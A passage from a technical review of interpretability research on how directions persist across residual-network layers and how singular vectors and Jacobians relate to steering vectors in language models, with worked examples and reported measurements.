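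In a residual network, adjacent layers receive similar inputs and similar backward signals, which both favour similar weight gradients. Measurements by Jeong and colleagues suggest that the inputs matter more, at least in networks with ReLU (an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero), although they emphasize the backward signals. At the end of training, the weight gradients of adjacent layers had a continuity of 0.79 on the input side but only 0.035 on the output side, which is no better than chance. This is probably because ReLU blocks the backward signal wherever a neuron is inactive, and different neurons are inactive in each layer. In networks without an activation function, output-side continuity reached 0.94. When Jeong and colleagues summed the ReLU gradients over all of training, output-side continuity was about 0.71.

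Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, proved that the layers' gradients are exactly equal in one case. Every layer of their linear network starts as the identity, and the network has to learn a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues. All layers stay identical throughout training. For example, if two layers have to learn a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, each layer learns to double the first coordinate. These conditions are very special, and *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) describes the case as something of a singularity.

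Similar gradients produce similar weights only if the accumulated updates are larger than the random initial weights. Jeong and colleagues tested this by changing the optimizer so that it made much smaller updates. Gradient continuity was still 0.945, but weight continuity stayed at the chance level of 0.047. When the same optimizer started from far smaller random weights, weight continuity rose to 0.958. The network with larger initial weights still classified 96.8% of test images correctly, compared with 88.5% for the one with smaller initial weights, so a network can work well without weight continuity.

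### What keeps the layers in a common frame

The second mechanism concerns whether the similarity lasts. Two residual layers with no activation function multiply their input by T₁ = I + W₁ and then by T₂ = I + W₂. For any rotation R, replacing T₁ with RT₁ and T₂ with T₂R⁻¹ leaves the product T₂T₁ unchanged. The weights can therefore change without changing the function the layers compute, and as they do, the two layers' singular vectors can become less aligned.

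The loss is constant along these flat directions, so the gradient has no component along them and plain gradient descent doesn't move along them. Adam, the optimizer Jeong and colleagues used, can, because it divides each coordinate of the gradient by that coordinate's typical recent size. For example, a steady gradient of (3, 1) has no component along (1, −3), but Adam turns it into roughly (1, 1), which does. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) demonstrates this on a matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the internal coordinates left the result of gradient descent unchanged up to rounding error, but changed the matrix Adam fitted by about a third of its size.

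An activation function such as ReLU removes the freedom to rotate a layer's coordinates, because it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that a quarter turn counterclockwise gives (0, 1). Rotating first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating one layer's coordinates therefore changes what the network computes, which tends to raise the loss. The residual connection makes the constraint stricter because it passes each activation on unrotated, so all layers have to use the same coordinates.

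Transformers also have this shared frame. *ARO* (2026) notes that rotating the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, preserves the function it computes only if every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, including the embedding and unembedding, is rotated the same way. This supports using cosine similarity to compare residual-stream vectors from different layers. However, the shared frame only prevents drift from erasing similarity that the gradients have already produced, and doesn't itself make layers use the same directions.

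### The tests on a 16-layer network

Jeong and colleagues trained a network with 16 residual layers, each 256 numbers wide, to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. At the first backward pass, before any weight had changed, the gradients had an input-side continuity of 0.95. The continuity of the weights rose from 0.04 at the start of training to 0.96 by the end. The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the network. In this table, both kinds of continuity refer to the top input singular vectors, and the chance level is 0.05. GELU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

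| Network | Continuity of gradients summed over training | Continuity of final weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, ReLU | 0.961 | 0.959 | 97.6% |
| Residual, no activation function | 0.851 | 0.257 | 90.9% |
| Residual, nonlinearity that respects rotation | 0.480 | 0.435 | 95.7% |
| No residual, ReLU | 0.106 | 0.360 | 72.7% |
| No residual, GELU | 0.162 | 0.225 | 93.9% |
| No residual, no activation function | 0.050 | 0.041 | 70.6% |

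Without residual connections, the summed gradients barely agreed, and weight continuity was between 0.04 and 0.36. With residual connections but no activation function, the gradients agreed well but the weights didn't, a mismatch that drift would cause.

Jeong and colleagues also tested the drift directly by training a residual network with no activation function, starting from tiny weights so that the updates dominated from the beginning. Weight continuity reached 0.99 after one pass through the data but fell to about 0.19 by the fifteenth, by which time the layers' top input directions had turned 83 to 90 degrees. They then repeated the experiment, removing the part of each update that lay along the flat directions. Over the period in which continuity fell to 0.16 in the unmodified network, it stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 in the modified one, though it later declined to 0.53 there. These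 runs used a single random seed, but they are good evidence that drift causes the collapse.

The evidence for the exact role of symmetry is weaker. The nonlinearity that respects rotation rescales each layer's output to length 1, so rotating before or after it gives the same result. Jeong and colleagues take its low continuity of 0.435 as evidence that high continuity comes from breaking rotational symmetry, rather than from nonlinearity alone. But the summed gradients in that network had a continuity of only 0.480, so the weights kept nearly all of the gradients' similarity. A leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of removing them) was about as nonlinear, and its network lost the same amount, 0.045, between gradients and weights. Its weights reached a continuity of 0.911 because its gradients were far more similar to begin with.

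These figures suggest that nonlinearity of either kind can stop the drift, and that the special coordinates help the gradients agree. Breaking the symmetry without nonlinearity didn't help. Continuity was 0.163 when a fixed rescaling of the coordinates replaced the activation function and 0.138 when a fixed reordering did, both lower than with no activation function.

Accuracy doesn't explain the differences in weight continuity either. A network with the S-shaped function tanh reached 97.0% accuracy and had a weight continuity of 0.846. One with a leaky ReLU that multiplied negative numbers by 0.7 reached nearly the same accuracy, 96.5%, but had a weight continuity of 0.194.

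### Reading and writing matrices in transformers

A transformer layer has several weight matrices that touch the residual stream. In attention, the query and key matrices turn activations into vectors whose dot products determine how much one token attends to another. The value matrix also reads from the stream, and the output matrix writes to it. In Llama-type models, the MLP has two reading matrices, Gate and Up, and a writing matrix, Down:

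MLP(x) = Down(SiLU(Gate x) × Up x)

The multiplication is coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU.

Jeong and colleagues trained small transformers of this type, with 8 layers and 34 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. Removing SiLU lowered Gate's input-side continuity from 0.662 to 0.366 and raised Up's from 0.225 to 0.359, while perplexity rose only from 41.9 to 43.2. Without SiLU, Gate and Up have interchangeable roles in the formula, which probably explains why their continuity ended up almost equal. Gate may have kept about half of its continuity because the transformer still had normalization. In the MNIST experiments, adding normalization to the residual network without an activation function raised continuity from 0.257 to 0.665. Jeong and colleagues trained each version of the transformer only once.

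In the full-sized Llama-3.1-8B, the matrices that write to the stream share output directions across adjacent layers, with an average cosine of 0.89 for the output matrix and 0.70 for Down. The matrices that read from the stream share input directions, with average cosines of 0.82 for query, 0.80 for Gate, 0.77 for key and 0.61 for Up. The value matrix averages only 0.13, which is still ten times the chance level.

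Four of five other language models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern. In Gemma-3-12B, the output sides of the writing matrices had little in common. In a separate comparison, the query and key matrices of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached only 0.20 and 0.14.

Ruscio and Thompson's formula for the weight gradient explains why the pattern depends on whether a matrix reads from or writes to the residual stream. The residual stream supplies the input a for a reading matrix and the backward signal δ for a writing matrix. Residual connections make these two quantities similar across layers. The other side of each matrix connects to coordinates inside one attention block or MLP, which have no direct connection to the corresponding coordinates in the next layer.

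It is less clear why the value matrix is an exception. Jeong and colleagues point out that no nonlinearity acts directly on its output, whereas softmax acts on the products of queries and keys. To test whether this matters, they applied SiLU to the value matrix's output in the small transformer. Continuity rose from 0.04 to 0.47 on the output side, but only from 0.20 to 0.33 on the input side, which faces the stream.

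Softmax also seems a poor explanation for the query and key matrices. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) points out that no coordinate-by-coordinate nonlinearity separates queries from keys, so rotating both together leaves the dot products that softmax receives unchanged. *GaugeQuant* (2026) adds that the rotary position encoding in many models permits such rotations only within separate two-dimensional planes, while the value and output matrices of a head can rotate freely. This difference in freedom can't account for the 0.13, because rotating a matrix's output doesn't change which input direction the matrix stretches most.

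Measurements of weight changes are inconclusive. Ruscio and Thompson compared seven base models with 14 versions of them that had undergone alignment training, which turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. They measured how much of each weight change fell along the 50 main directions of the layer's input. For query and key matrices, the share was 2.08 times what random changes would give, compared with 1.36 times for a group containing the value, Gate and Up matrices. The lower figure fits the value matrix's low continuity but not Gate's continuity of 0.80.

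### From shared reading directions to steering

If the reading matrices of many layers had the same top input direction, a vector added along that direction would strongly affect all of them, because the residual connection delivers a copy to each. The Llama-3.1-8B results make this plausible for neighbouring layers. They are weaker evidence for distant layers, since a cosine of 0.82 between adjacent layers corresponds to a turn of 35 degrees. If successive turns were unrelated, the cosine after ten layers would be about 0.14. Jeong and colleagues' plots show the top directions following a smooth curve through the layers, so a vector aligned with the top direction at layer 15 may no longer be aligned with the one at layer 25.

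A single shared direction also can't be the steering vector for many concepts. Steering toward formality and steering toward refusal require different vectors, and at most one of them can lie along the top direction. In the MNIST network with ReLU, the top input directions had a continuity of 0.96, but the second ones had only about 0.2. Jeong and colleagues didn't compare any singular vectors with concept directions or steer any model.

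*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) gives the clearest example of a single direction that many layers use. This direction is the average activation over ordinary text, and in the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 it keeps most MLP neurons switched off by default. When Tuomi removed it from the residual stream at layer 10, the share of strongly active neurons rose from about 1% to nearly 10%. Replacing it with a random direction of the same size had almost the same effect as removing it. Replacing it with the average direction from layer 18, which has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with layer 10's, changed almost nothing, so the neurons at layer 10 could use a direction taken from eight layers later.

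But this direction is what activations on ordinary text have in common, not a representation of a concept. It works as a threshold for the neurons. Other models showed the same kind of threshold, but the similarity between distant layers was specific to Phi-2.

The top singular vectors may also reflect the average activation. In Phi-2, a typical neuron's input weights have a cosine of 0.07 to 0.12 with the average direction, compared with 0.013 for a random direction, so the MLP's reading matrix stretches the average direction roughly five to nine times as much. Since the averages of adjacent layers are nearly parallel, they would produce high continuity if they dominated the singular vectors. Neither Tuomi nor Jeong and colleagues tested this.

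If the explanation is right, it counts against using continuity to justify steering with a difference in means. Examples with and without a trait both contain the average activation, so subtracting one mean from the other removes most of it. The steering vector would then contain little of the direction that the layers share most strongly. Concept directions could still persist through weaker singular vectors, but testing this requires extracting the concept directions at several layers and comparing them.

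## Measurements of how a direction changes from layer to layer

Researchers measure directions in the activations because the weights alone can't show whether a concept keeps its direction through the layers. Some track the displacement that a steering vector causes. Others extract a concept's vector separately at every layer and compare the vectors.

### Following a displacement

To follow a displacement through the layers, a researcher runs the model twice on the same text, adding αv at one layer in only one of the runs, and subtracts one run's activations from the other's at every later layer. The text must be fixed because if the steered model writes its own continuation, the two runs soon contain different words, and the difference in activations reflects those words as well as the vector.

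Averaging the cosines over tokens can give a very different answer from taking the cosine of the average displacement. Suppose v is (1, 0) and the displacements on two tokens are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Each has a cosine of 0.45 with v, so the average cosine is 0.45. But the average displacement is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with v.

The residual connection copies any vector forward, so a high cosine between layers is informative only if random vectors of the same length have a lower one. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used random vectors as a baseline for effects on the output. They steered four language models toward or away from risk, and also added eight random directions per model at the same layers and strengths. They counted a steering effect only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations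 from the random directions' average. An untrained copy of the network is also a useful comparison, because it shows how much the architecture alone makes any vector persist.

Shih and colleagues used a subtraction test to check whether an effect still depends on the added vector. Tracking the displacement across layers instead measures its direction.

### Extracting the vector again at each layer

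Researchers can measure how a direction changes between layers without steering the model. They keep the texts, token position and formula fixed, compute the difference in mean activations over the texts at each layer, and take the cosine between layers. Random vectors are a poor control because two independent ones have a cosine near zero, while two vectors computed from the same texts at different layers don't, even if the texts have nothing in common.

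A better control is to shuffle the labels. The researcher calls texts "formal" or "casual" at random and repeats the whole computation. Whatever similarity between layers remains can't come from formality. (Agreement between individual examples and the steering vector within one layer, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures, is a separate matter.)

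### Trained steering vectors at every layer

Sinii and colleagues tracked the displacements caused by vectors they had trained rather than extracted. They froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, in a separate run for each layer, used reinforcement learning to find a vector that improved the model's answers to mathematics problems. For most layers in Qwen, the vector raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to between 35% and 40%, compared with 43.8% from training all the weights.

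Since many layers worked about equally well, a vector added at an early layer might turn into the one trained for a later layer. To test this, Sinii and colleagues computed two average cosines at each later layer. Consistency compares each token's displacement with the mean displacement over all tokens, and match compares it with the vector trained for that later layer. The table gives both for a vector added at layer 0, the first layer.

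| | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, consistency | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, match | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Llama, consistency | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Llama, match | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Vectors added in the middle of the network behaved similarly. For one added at layer 14 of Qwen, the cosine between the displacement and the later layer's vector was 0.53 after one layer, 0.23 after three and 0.13 after five. In Llama it had already fallen to 0.29 after one layer. At 0.13, less than 2% of the displacement's squared length lies along the later layer's vector, so an early vector doesn't turn into the later ones.

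Neither statistic directly measures the persistence of the displacement, because neither is the cosine between the displacement and the vector that Sinii and colleagues added. Consistency comes closer, but the residual connection produces some of it automatically by copying the added vector forward. Suppose each token's displacement is the sum of the added vector v, with length 1, and a response of length 2 in a direction unrelated to v and to the responses on other tokens. Consistency is then 0.45, even though the layers' responses share no direction across tokens. Copying could therefore explain much of why consistency never fell below about 0.29 in Qwen.

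Consistency rose again, from 0.31 to 0.57 over the last layers of Qwen and from 0.24 at layer 11 to 0.57 in Llama. Copying can't explain this rise, so the later layers must have added something that the displacements share or removed some of what differed between tokens.

### Persistence and convergence

The displacements also became similar to each other. Sinii and colleagues averaged the final displacement over tokens for each injection layer in Qwen and compared the averages. Excluding the last layer, every pair of averages had a cosine of at least 0.75, and the averages formed two clusters, layers 0 to 17 and layers 18 to 26. The last layer's average had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others.

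This convergence doesn't require any direction to persist. Suppose the vector for layer 5 is (1, 0, 0), the vector for layer 15 is (0, 1, 0), and the layers after 15 turn both into (0, 0, 1). The final displacements are identical, yet neither vector has kept its direction. A theory of persistent directions would make the stronger prediction that the displacement from layer 5 still points along (1, 0, 0) at the end.

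Convergence is also weaker on single tokens than in the averages. At the last layer of Qwen, consistency was 0.57 for a vector added at layer 0 and 0.70 for one added at layer 10. If the two average displacements have a cosine of 0.75 and the rest of each token's displacement is unrelated, the cosine between the two displacements on a single token is 0.57 × 0.70 × 0.75, or about 0.30.

I think the shared reward is the most likely cause of the convergence. The vectors were all trained to improve the same answers, so I would expect them to change the output in related ways. Later layers might instead send most displacements toward one output direction, as the singular-vector argument allows. Random vectors, or vectors trained for another task, could help distinguish between these explanations, but Sinii and colleagues' comparison includes neither.

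Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect, so a low match between two layers doesn't prove that they use different mechanisms. Sinii and colleagues tested for this at layers 14 and 15 by training two more vectors at each layer, perpendicular to the first and to each other. Accuracy fell with each new vector, and they concluded that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms.

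*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a much milder decline. The researchers trained a set of vectors at several layers at once to reproduce the gains of a model trained with reinforcement learning, then trained further sets, each perpendicular to all earlier ones. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first set scored 67.5% on a science benchmark and the eighth still scored 62.0%. In larger models, the later sets' scores stayed closer to the first set's. If so many vectors work at the same layers, the one that a training run finds is partly arbitrary, and the displacement from a vector at an earlier layer could have the same effect without resembling it. The low match is therefore good evidence against a single direction that all layers share, but weaker evidence about mechanisms.

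### What the last two layers do

A vector added at the last layer acts directly on the token scores, because no later layer processes it. In Qwen, the trained vector has a cosine similarity of 0.37 with the unembedding row for "To", and it raises the probability of that word mainly at the start of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to each prompt without steering the model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

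Llama's last-layer vector had a much smaller effect, raising accuracy only from 11.7% to 14.7%. It mainly made "Step" more likely as the first word. When the model always chose its most probable token, appending "Step" to the prompt gave higher accuracy than the vector, plausibly because the vector also disturbs every later word.

One layer earlier, Qwen's vector reached 36.9%, compared with 29.4% at the last layer. To find out what the final block contributed, Sinii and colleagues added this vector at different points:

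- When they added it after the block, only the direct path remained, and accuracy fell to about that of the last-layer vector.
- When they added it between attention and the MLP, it kept more than half of its gain.
- When they also supplied it to the value matrix of one particular attention head, the rest of the gain returned.

The third result doesn't depend on which tokens attend to which. Attention weights sum to 1, so if every token's value contains the same extra vector, the weighted average of the values contains it too. The vector therefore works largely through the MLP, which then promotes words such as "calculations" in place of "solution", along with line breaks and the markers that open comments in code. In Llama, the vector kept about 70% of its gain without attention, and no single head accounted for the rest.

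Cai and colleagues found a similar change near the output. Their vectors for late layers pointed toward words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", while those for earlier layers had no clear interpretation but steered better. Varying a late vector's strength with each token's activation improved its performance at all four late layers they tested. A fixed vector added earlier may work without this adjustment because the remaining layers can process it differently for each token.

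Qwen also has two layers where steering fails for a reason unrelated to direction. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, while those at layers 22 and 25 reached 35.5% and 38.2%. Sinii and colleagues traced the loss to the normalization at the start of layer 25, because a vector trained for the point just after that normalization recovered most of the difference. Even if the residual connection carries a vector forward unchanged, the next layer's normalization can limit its effect.

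### Concept vectors that turn together

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) extracted a separate vector at each layer for each of a set of mathematical concepts, such as group, metric space and tree. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts for each concept. The concept's vector at a layer is the mean activation at the last token of its texts, minus the average of these means over all concepts. Gangloff used four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

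The cosine similarity between a concept's vectors at adjacent layers was between 0.88 and 0.90, and it decayed over about 10 or 11 layers. Gangloff then repeated the measurement with 20 pseudo-concepts, each built from 90 random texts from the whole collection, and got the same numbers. The change in direction between layers is therefore a property of the residual stream rather than of the concepts.

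A cosine of 0.9 between adjacent layers does not show that the network maintains a concept's direction, because a control vector that represents nothing has an equally high cosine. A layer can produce this number by copying most of its input forward. If a layer keeps a vector of length 1 and adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.5, the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.89. If ten layers in a row each add a new perpendicular part in the same proportion, the cosine between the first and last vectors falls to about 0.33, even though every layer has kept the original vector.

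The relations between concepts changed far less than the vectors did. Gangloff computed the cosine between every pair of concepts at each layer and found that these cosines correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 across layers. For example, if "group" is close to "ring" and far from "tree" at one layer, the same is true at another.

A rotation has this effect. For example, the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. Rotating both by 60 degrees gives (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.39, 0.92). Each has a cosine of 0.5 with its earlier version, but their cosine with each other is still 0.6.

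The correlation alone doesn't establish a rotation, because it ignores uniform shrinkage. If each layer added unrelated material to every concept's vector, all the pairwise cosines would shrink in proportion and the correlation could stay high. Gangloff's other test, which is more informative, fits an orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) between two layers on 75% of the concepts and uses it to predict the vectors of the remaining 25%. For adjacent layers, the predictions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the true vectors, compared with 0.87 to 0.96 when each vector was assumed to stay the same. For layers four apart, the cosines were 0.79 to 0.91 with the map and 0.58 to 0.79 when no change was assumed. If the layers had only added unrelated material, a map fitted on some concepts couldn't have helped to predict the others.

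These results fit a rotating frame better than fixed directions, because the concept vectors turn, largely together. The coordinates stay the same, but the layers add vectors that depend on each concept in a similar way. Rotation is only part of the change, since the map between layers four apart leaves between 17% and 38% of the squared length unexplained. The turning also isn't uniform. A concept's vectors resemble each other more within each of three groups of layers than between them, and the groups meet roughly a quarter and seven tenths of the way through the network.

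Gangloff cautions that the same texts supply the vectors at every layer, so the vectors share sampling noise, which can inflate both the correlations and the map's performance. Gangloff also notes that vectors computed from two halves of a concept's texts have a reliability of only about 0.70 in the middle layers, which limits the cosine that any single concept can reach.

Steering vectors from different layers can still be fairly similar. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 between steering vectors from different datasets, each taken at its own selected layer, except for vectors from very early layers. These high cosines are evidence that the direction is stable across layers only to the extent that the selected layers are far apart.

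### Whether an added vector turns as well

Gangloff's map describes averages over ordinary text. The network may not apply the same rotation to an added vector, because a later layer may compute its concept vector afresh from the text. If an added vector did rotate with the frame, the displacement it causes would keep matching the vectors of later layers. In Sinii and colleagues' models, the displacement soon stopped matching them, though these trained vectors may not be comparable to concept vectors. Gangloff's vectors steered generated text only weakly.

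One experiment suggests that the copied vector can be enough to steer the model. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes one such direction at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B. Adding it at earlier layers steered the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. The paper attributes this to the early addition placing the layer-28 pattern directly into the residual stream. The dictionaries of adjacent layers contained similar directions. Related features in more distant layers had less similar directions and seemed to activate the layer-28 feature through more complex computation.

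If this holds more widely, it is safer to reuse a vector at a layer before the one it was extracted from than at a layer after it. When a vector extracted at layer 28 is added at layer 20, the residual connection can carry it forward to layer 28. Steering at layer 20 with a vector extracted at layer 10 depends on the later layers still responding to the old direction. It therefore makes sense to extract the vector at the layer where it will be used, or later.

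### Recovery after a large perturbation

In *Transformer Dynamics*, a year before their study of Jacobians, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tested what happens when an activation is far from normal. They recorded activations from all layers of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 texts, found the two directions along which the activations varied most, and laid a grid of points over the plane containing those directions. For a single prompt, they replaced the activation at one layer with the activation for a grid point and followed it through the next six layers.

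After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the activations tended to return toward their original path in the plane. They often ended far from it after replacements at layer 0, and they recovered even less after replacements near the output. Fernando and Guitchounts interpret the recovery as self-correction, similar to the way an attractor in a dynamical system draws in nearby states.

The experiment tracks only two of 4,096 dimensions, so it doesn't show that the network corrects every displacement in this way. If the network did, steering in the middle layers should fail, because the displacement would vanish. A random steering vector has only 0.05% of its squared length in a given plane, so the activation can return to its old position in the plane while staying displaced in the other dimensions. The replacement is also much cruder than steering, since it discards everything about the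 prompt that the two directions don't capture. Fernando and Guitchounts note that it may not show how the model responds to subtler changes.

### Leading subspaces before and after steering

For each injection layer of Qwen3-4B, Cai and colleagues recorded activations one layer later, with and without the steering vector, and found the 20 directions along which each set of activations varied most. They scored the overlap between the subspaces spanned by the two sets of directions by averaging the cosines of the angles between them. Identical subspaces score 1, and unrelated ones would score about 0.08 in this model's 2,560 dimensions.

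The overlap stayed close to 1 for steering at early and middle layers, where the variance along the leading directions hardly changed and the mean activation moved little. Near the output, the overlap fell, the variance changed modestly, and the mean activation moved further. Steering also worked less well there.

An overlap near 1 does not show whether the displacement keeps pointing along the added vector. Cai and colleagues added the same vector to every token and subtracted each set's mean before finding its leading directions. Subtracting the mean removes the added vector, so the overlap at the injection layer is exactly 1 for any vector, including a random one. One layer later, it stays near 1 if that layer responds weakly or in much the same way on every token. The result does suggest that early and middle steering leaves the main variation between tokens intact, so the later layers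 still receive the information they normally use.

### Errors that exaggerate persistence

Using the same texts at every layer is the easiest error to fix. The researcher computes the layer-10 vector from one half of the texts and the layer-20 vector from the other, so they don't share sampling noise. Noise in each vector still makes the cosine between them too low, but the researcher can correct for that. If vectors from the two halves have a cosine of 0.70 within each layer and 0.56 across layers, the corrected value is 0.56/0.70, or 0.80. Splitting the texts doesn't remove features that vary with the concept in both halves, such as the topic of the formal texts.

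A component shared by all concept vectors can make unrelated concepts look like one persistent direction. Gangloff also built vectors by subtracting a single collection of generic mathematical texts instead of the average over all concepts. Vectors for different concepts at the same layer then had average cosines of 0.68 to 0.79, because they all contained the same large component. Subtracting the average over concepts gave an average cosine of about zero. A cosine of 0.75 between a concept's vectors at two layers therefore needs to be compared with the cosine between one concept's vector at the first layer and a different concept's vector at the second. If that cosine is just as high, the shared component explains the result. Raw activations have a similar problem because they include whatever all texts have in common. This complicates Fernando and Guitchounts's finding that the cosine between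 raw activations at successive steps of the network rises with depth.

The residual connection is harder to remove because steering partly relies on it. Besides comparing with random vectors and an untrained network, one can subtract αv from the displacement. The remainder is the later layers' response. If a random vector of the same length produces a remainder that is just as consistent across tokens, the later layers are not responding to anything specific about the steering vector.

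## Whether dominant directions make good steering vectors

If a network amplifies some directions far more than others, a researcher could steer along those directions instead of computing a vector from examples of a trait. Several groups have tried this or something close to it, but they took the top directions from different matrices. These directions can be unrelated, so successful steering with directions from one matrix is not evidence that directions from another will work.

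### Four matrices and their top directions

For a vector g, the outer product ggᵀ is a matrix that stretches only along g. Averaging outer products over many vectors gives a matrix whose top eigenvector is the direction along which those vectors are largest overall. Two of the four matrices that researchers have used or examined are averages of this kind:

- PᵀP, where P is the Jacobian from the steered layer to a later one. Its top eigenvector is P's top input singular vector, the small displacement that the network amplifies most.
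- C, the covariance of the activations, which is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ, where μ is the mean activation. Its top eigenvector, the first principal component, is the direction along which activations vary most. Some methods replace h − μ with the differences between paired examples.
- M, the average of ∇f(h)∇f(h)ᵀ, where f is a predictor trained to recognize a concept from an activation and ∇f(h) is its gradient. Its top eigenvector is the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive.
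- H, the Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of a behavioural loss L(v). The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of a target token when the operator adds αv. The top eigenvector of H is the direction in which the loss curves most.

Suppose two formal texts have activations (1, 4) and (1, −4), and two casual texts have (−1, 4) and (−1, −4). The later layers turn an activation (x, y) into (2x + 2y, x − y). The first number shifts every token's score by the same amount, and the second is the log-odds of "Greetings" against "Hey".

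| Matrix | Top direction | Change in log-odds from a vector of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PᵀP | (1, 1) | 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | −1 |
| M | (1, 0) | +1 |
| H | (1, −1) | +1.41 |

The later layers stretch (1, 1) by a factor of 2.8 and (1, −1) by only 1.4, but changes along (1, 1) don't affect the softmax output. The activations vary most in y, which is unrelated to formality. The predictor f(x, y) = x separates the texts perfectly, and its gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. The loss for "Greetings" depends only on x − y, so it curves only along (1, −1).

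An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so (0, 1) and (0, −1) are both top directions of C, although they change the log-odds in opposite ways. Steering therefore requires choosing a sign, which *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) does by checking how the direction correlates with the concept labels.

With paired differences, the top direction also depends on how the texts are paired. Pairing each formal text with the casual text that has the same y makes both differences (2, 0), so the top direction is (1, 0). The other pairing gives differences of (2, 8) and (2, −8), so the top direction is (0, 1). The difference in means is (2, 0) for both pairings.

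### Steering along the most amplified directions

A 2024 forum post, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced MELBO, a method for finding steering vectors without examples of a trait. It adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts the vector's direction to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The reasoning is that if a vector has an unusually large effect for its length, later layers must use that direction. Random vectors of the same length usually changed nothing or only made the model rephrase its normal answer. One MELBO vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made Qwen-1.8B-Base reason step by step and raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%.

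For small R, the later activation changes by about RPv, where P is the Jacobian and v has length 1. This change has squared length R²vᵀPᵀPv, which is largest when v is the top input singular vector of P. A reader commented on the post that one could therefore, in principle, use the singular vectors of the Jacobian and skip the training. The post's author had already tried the top eigenvectors of the objective's second-derivative matrix at v = 0, and they did nothing interesting at any strength. That matrix is 2R²PᵀP, so its eigenvectors are the singular vectors the reader suggested. However, the test covered only one prompt and one small model.

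The two methods can disagree because steering vectors are not small. Suppose the later layers turn a displacement (x, y) into (x², 2y). At zero, the Jacobian responds only to y, so its top direction is (0, 1). But at length 5, (5, 0) becomes (25, 0) and (0, 5) becomes (0, 10), so MELBO would choose (1, 0).

Ayyub and Strand returned to the Jacobian with more success in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*. Their method, Power Steering, finds the singular vectors by power iteration on PᵀP. Automatic differentiation, the standard tool for computing gradients, can multiply a vector by P and then by Pᵀ without building P, which would have 26 million entries in Qwen3-14B.

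The block version of the method iterates several vectors at once and keeps them perpendicular, which yields the top few singular vectors in about 15 forward passes per pair of layers. The researcher runs the iteration on one fixed matrix, so Power Steering doesn't depend on Li and Altafini's idea that the layers themselves perform power iteration.

Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering with MELBO and difference in means on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's evaluations of advanced AI risks. They measured the difference in score between two answers at the first token, and also had a language model judge sampled text. Power Steering and MELBO both steered more strongly than difference in means, and their vectors transferred better from one evaluation to another. Power Steering nearly matched MELBO on first-token scores but did modestly worse on sampled text. Power Steering's linear approximation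 therefore captures most of what MELBO finds, with a fraction of the computation.

However, neither method takes the desired behaviour as an input, so someone has to find out what each of the resulting vectors does. *Power Steering*, an earlier post on the method, describes how this was done in a test of whether a model defers to human correction. The researcher computed 12 vectors with each method and kept the one from each that shifted the answers most and most steadily. For Power Steering, this was not the vector with the largest singular value. Difference in means gives only one vector, whose meaning and sign come from the examples. It was the weaker method in this test too, but it never stopped the model from choosing an answer, whereas strong steering with the other vectors often did.

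The post also describes the same arithmetic experiment on a newer base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A vector added at layer 7 raised accuracy from 6% to 90%, but it was the second singular vector, not the first. On harder word problems, the same vector lowered accuracy from 79% to 68%.

The top singular vector can be a poor steering vector even when the network amplifies exactly the right features, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other and so can't all line up with features that aren't. Suppose the later layers respond equally strongly to two features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and write perpendicular outputs for them. The top singular vector is (0.89, 0.45), which matches neither feature but has a cosine of 0.89 with each, so it activates both. The second, (0.45, −0.89), also matches neither, and it activates the first feature while suppressing the second.

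### Aiming at a chosen output

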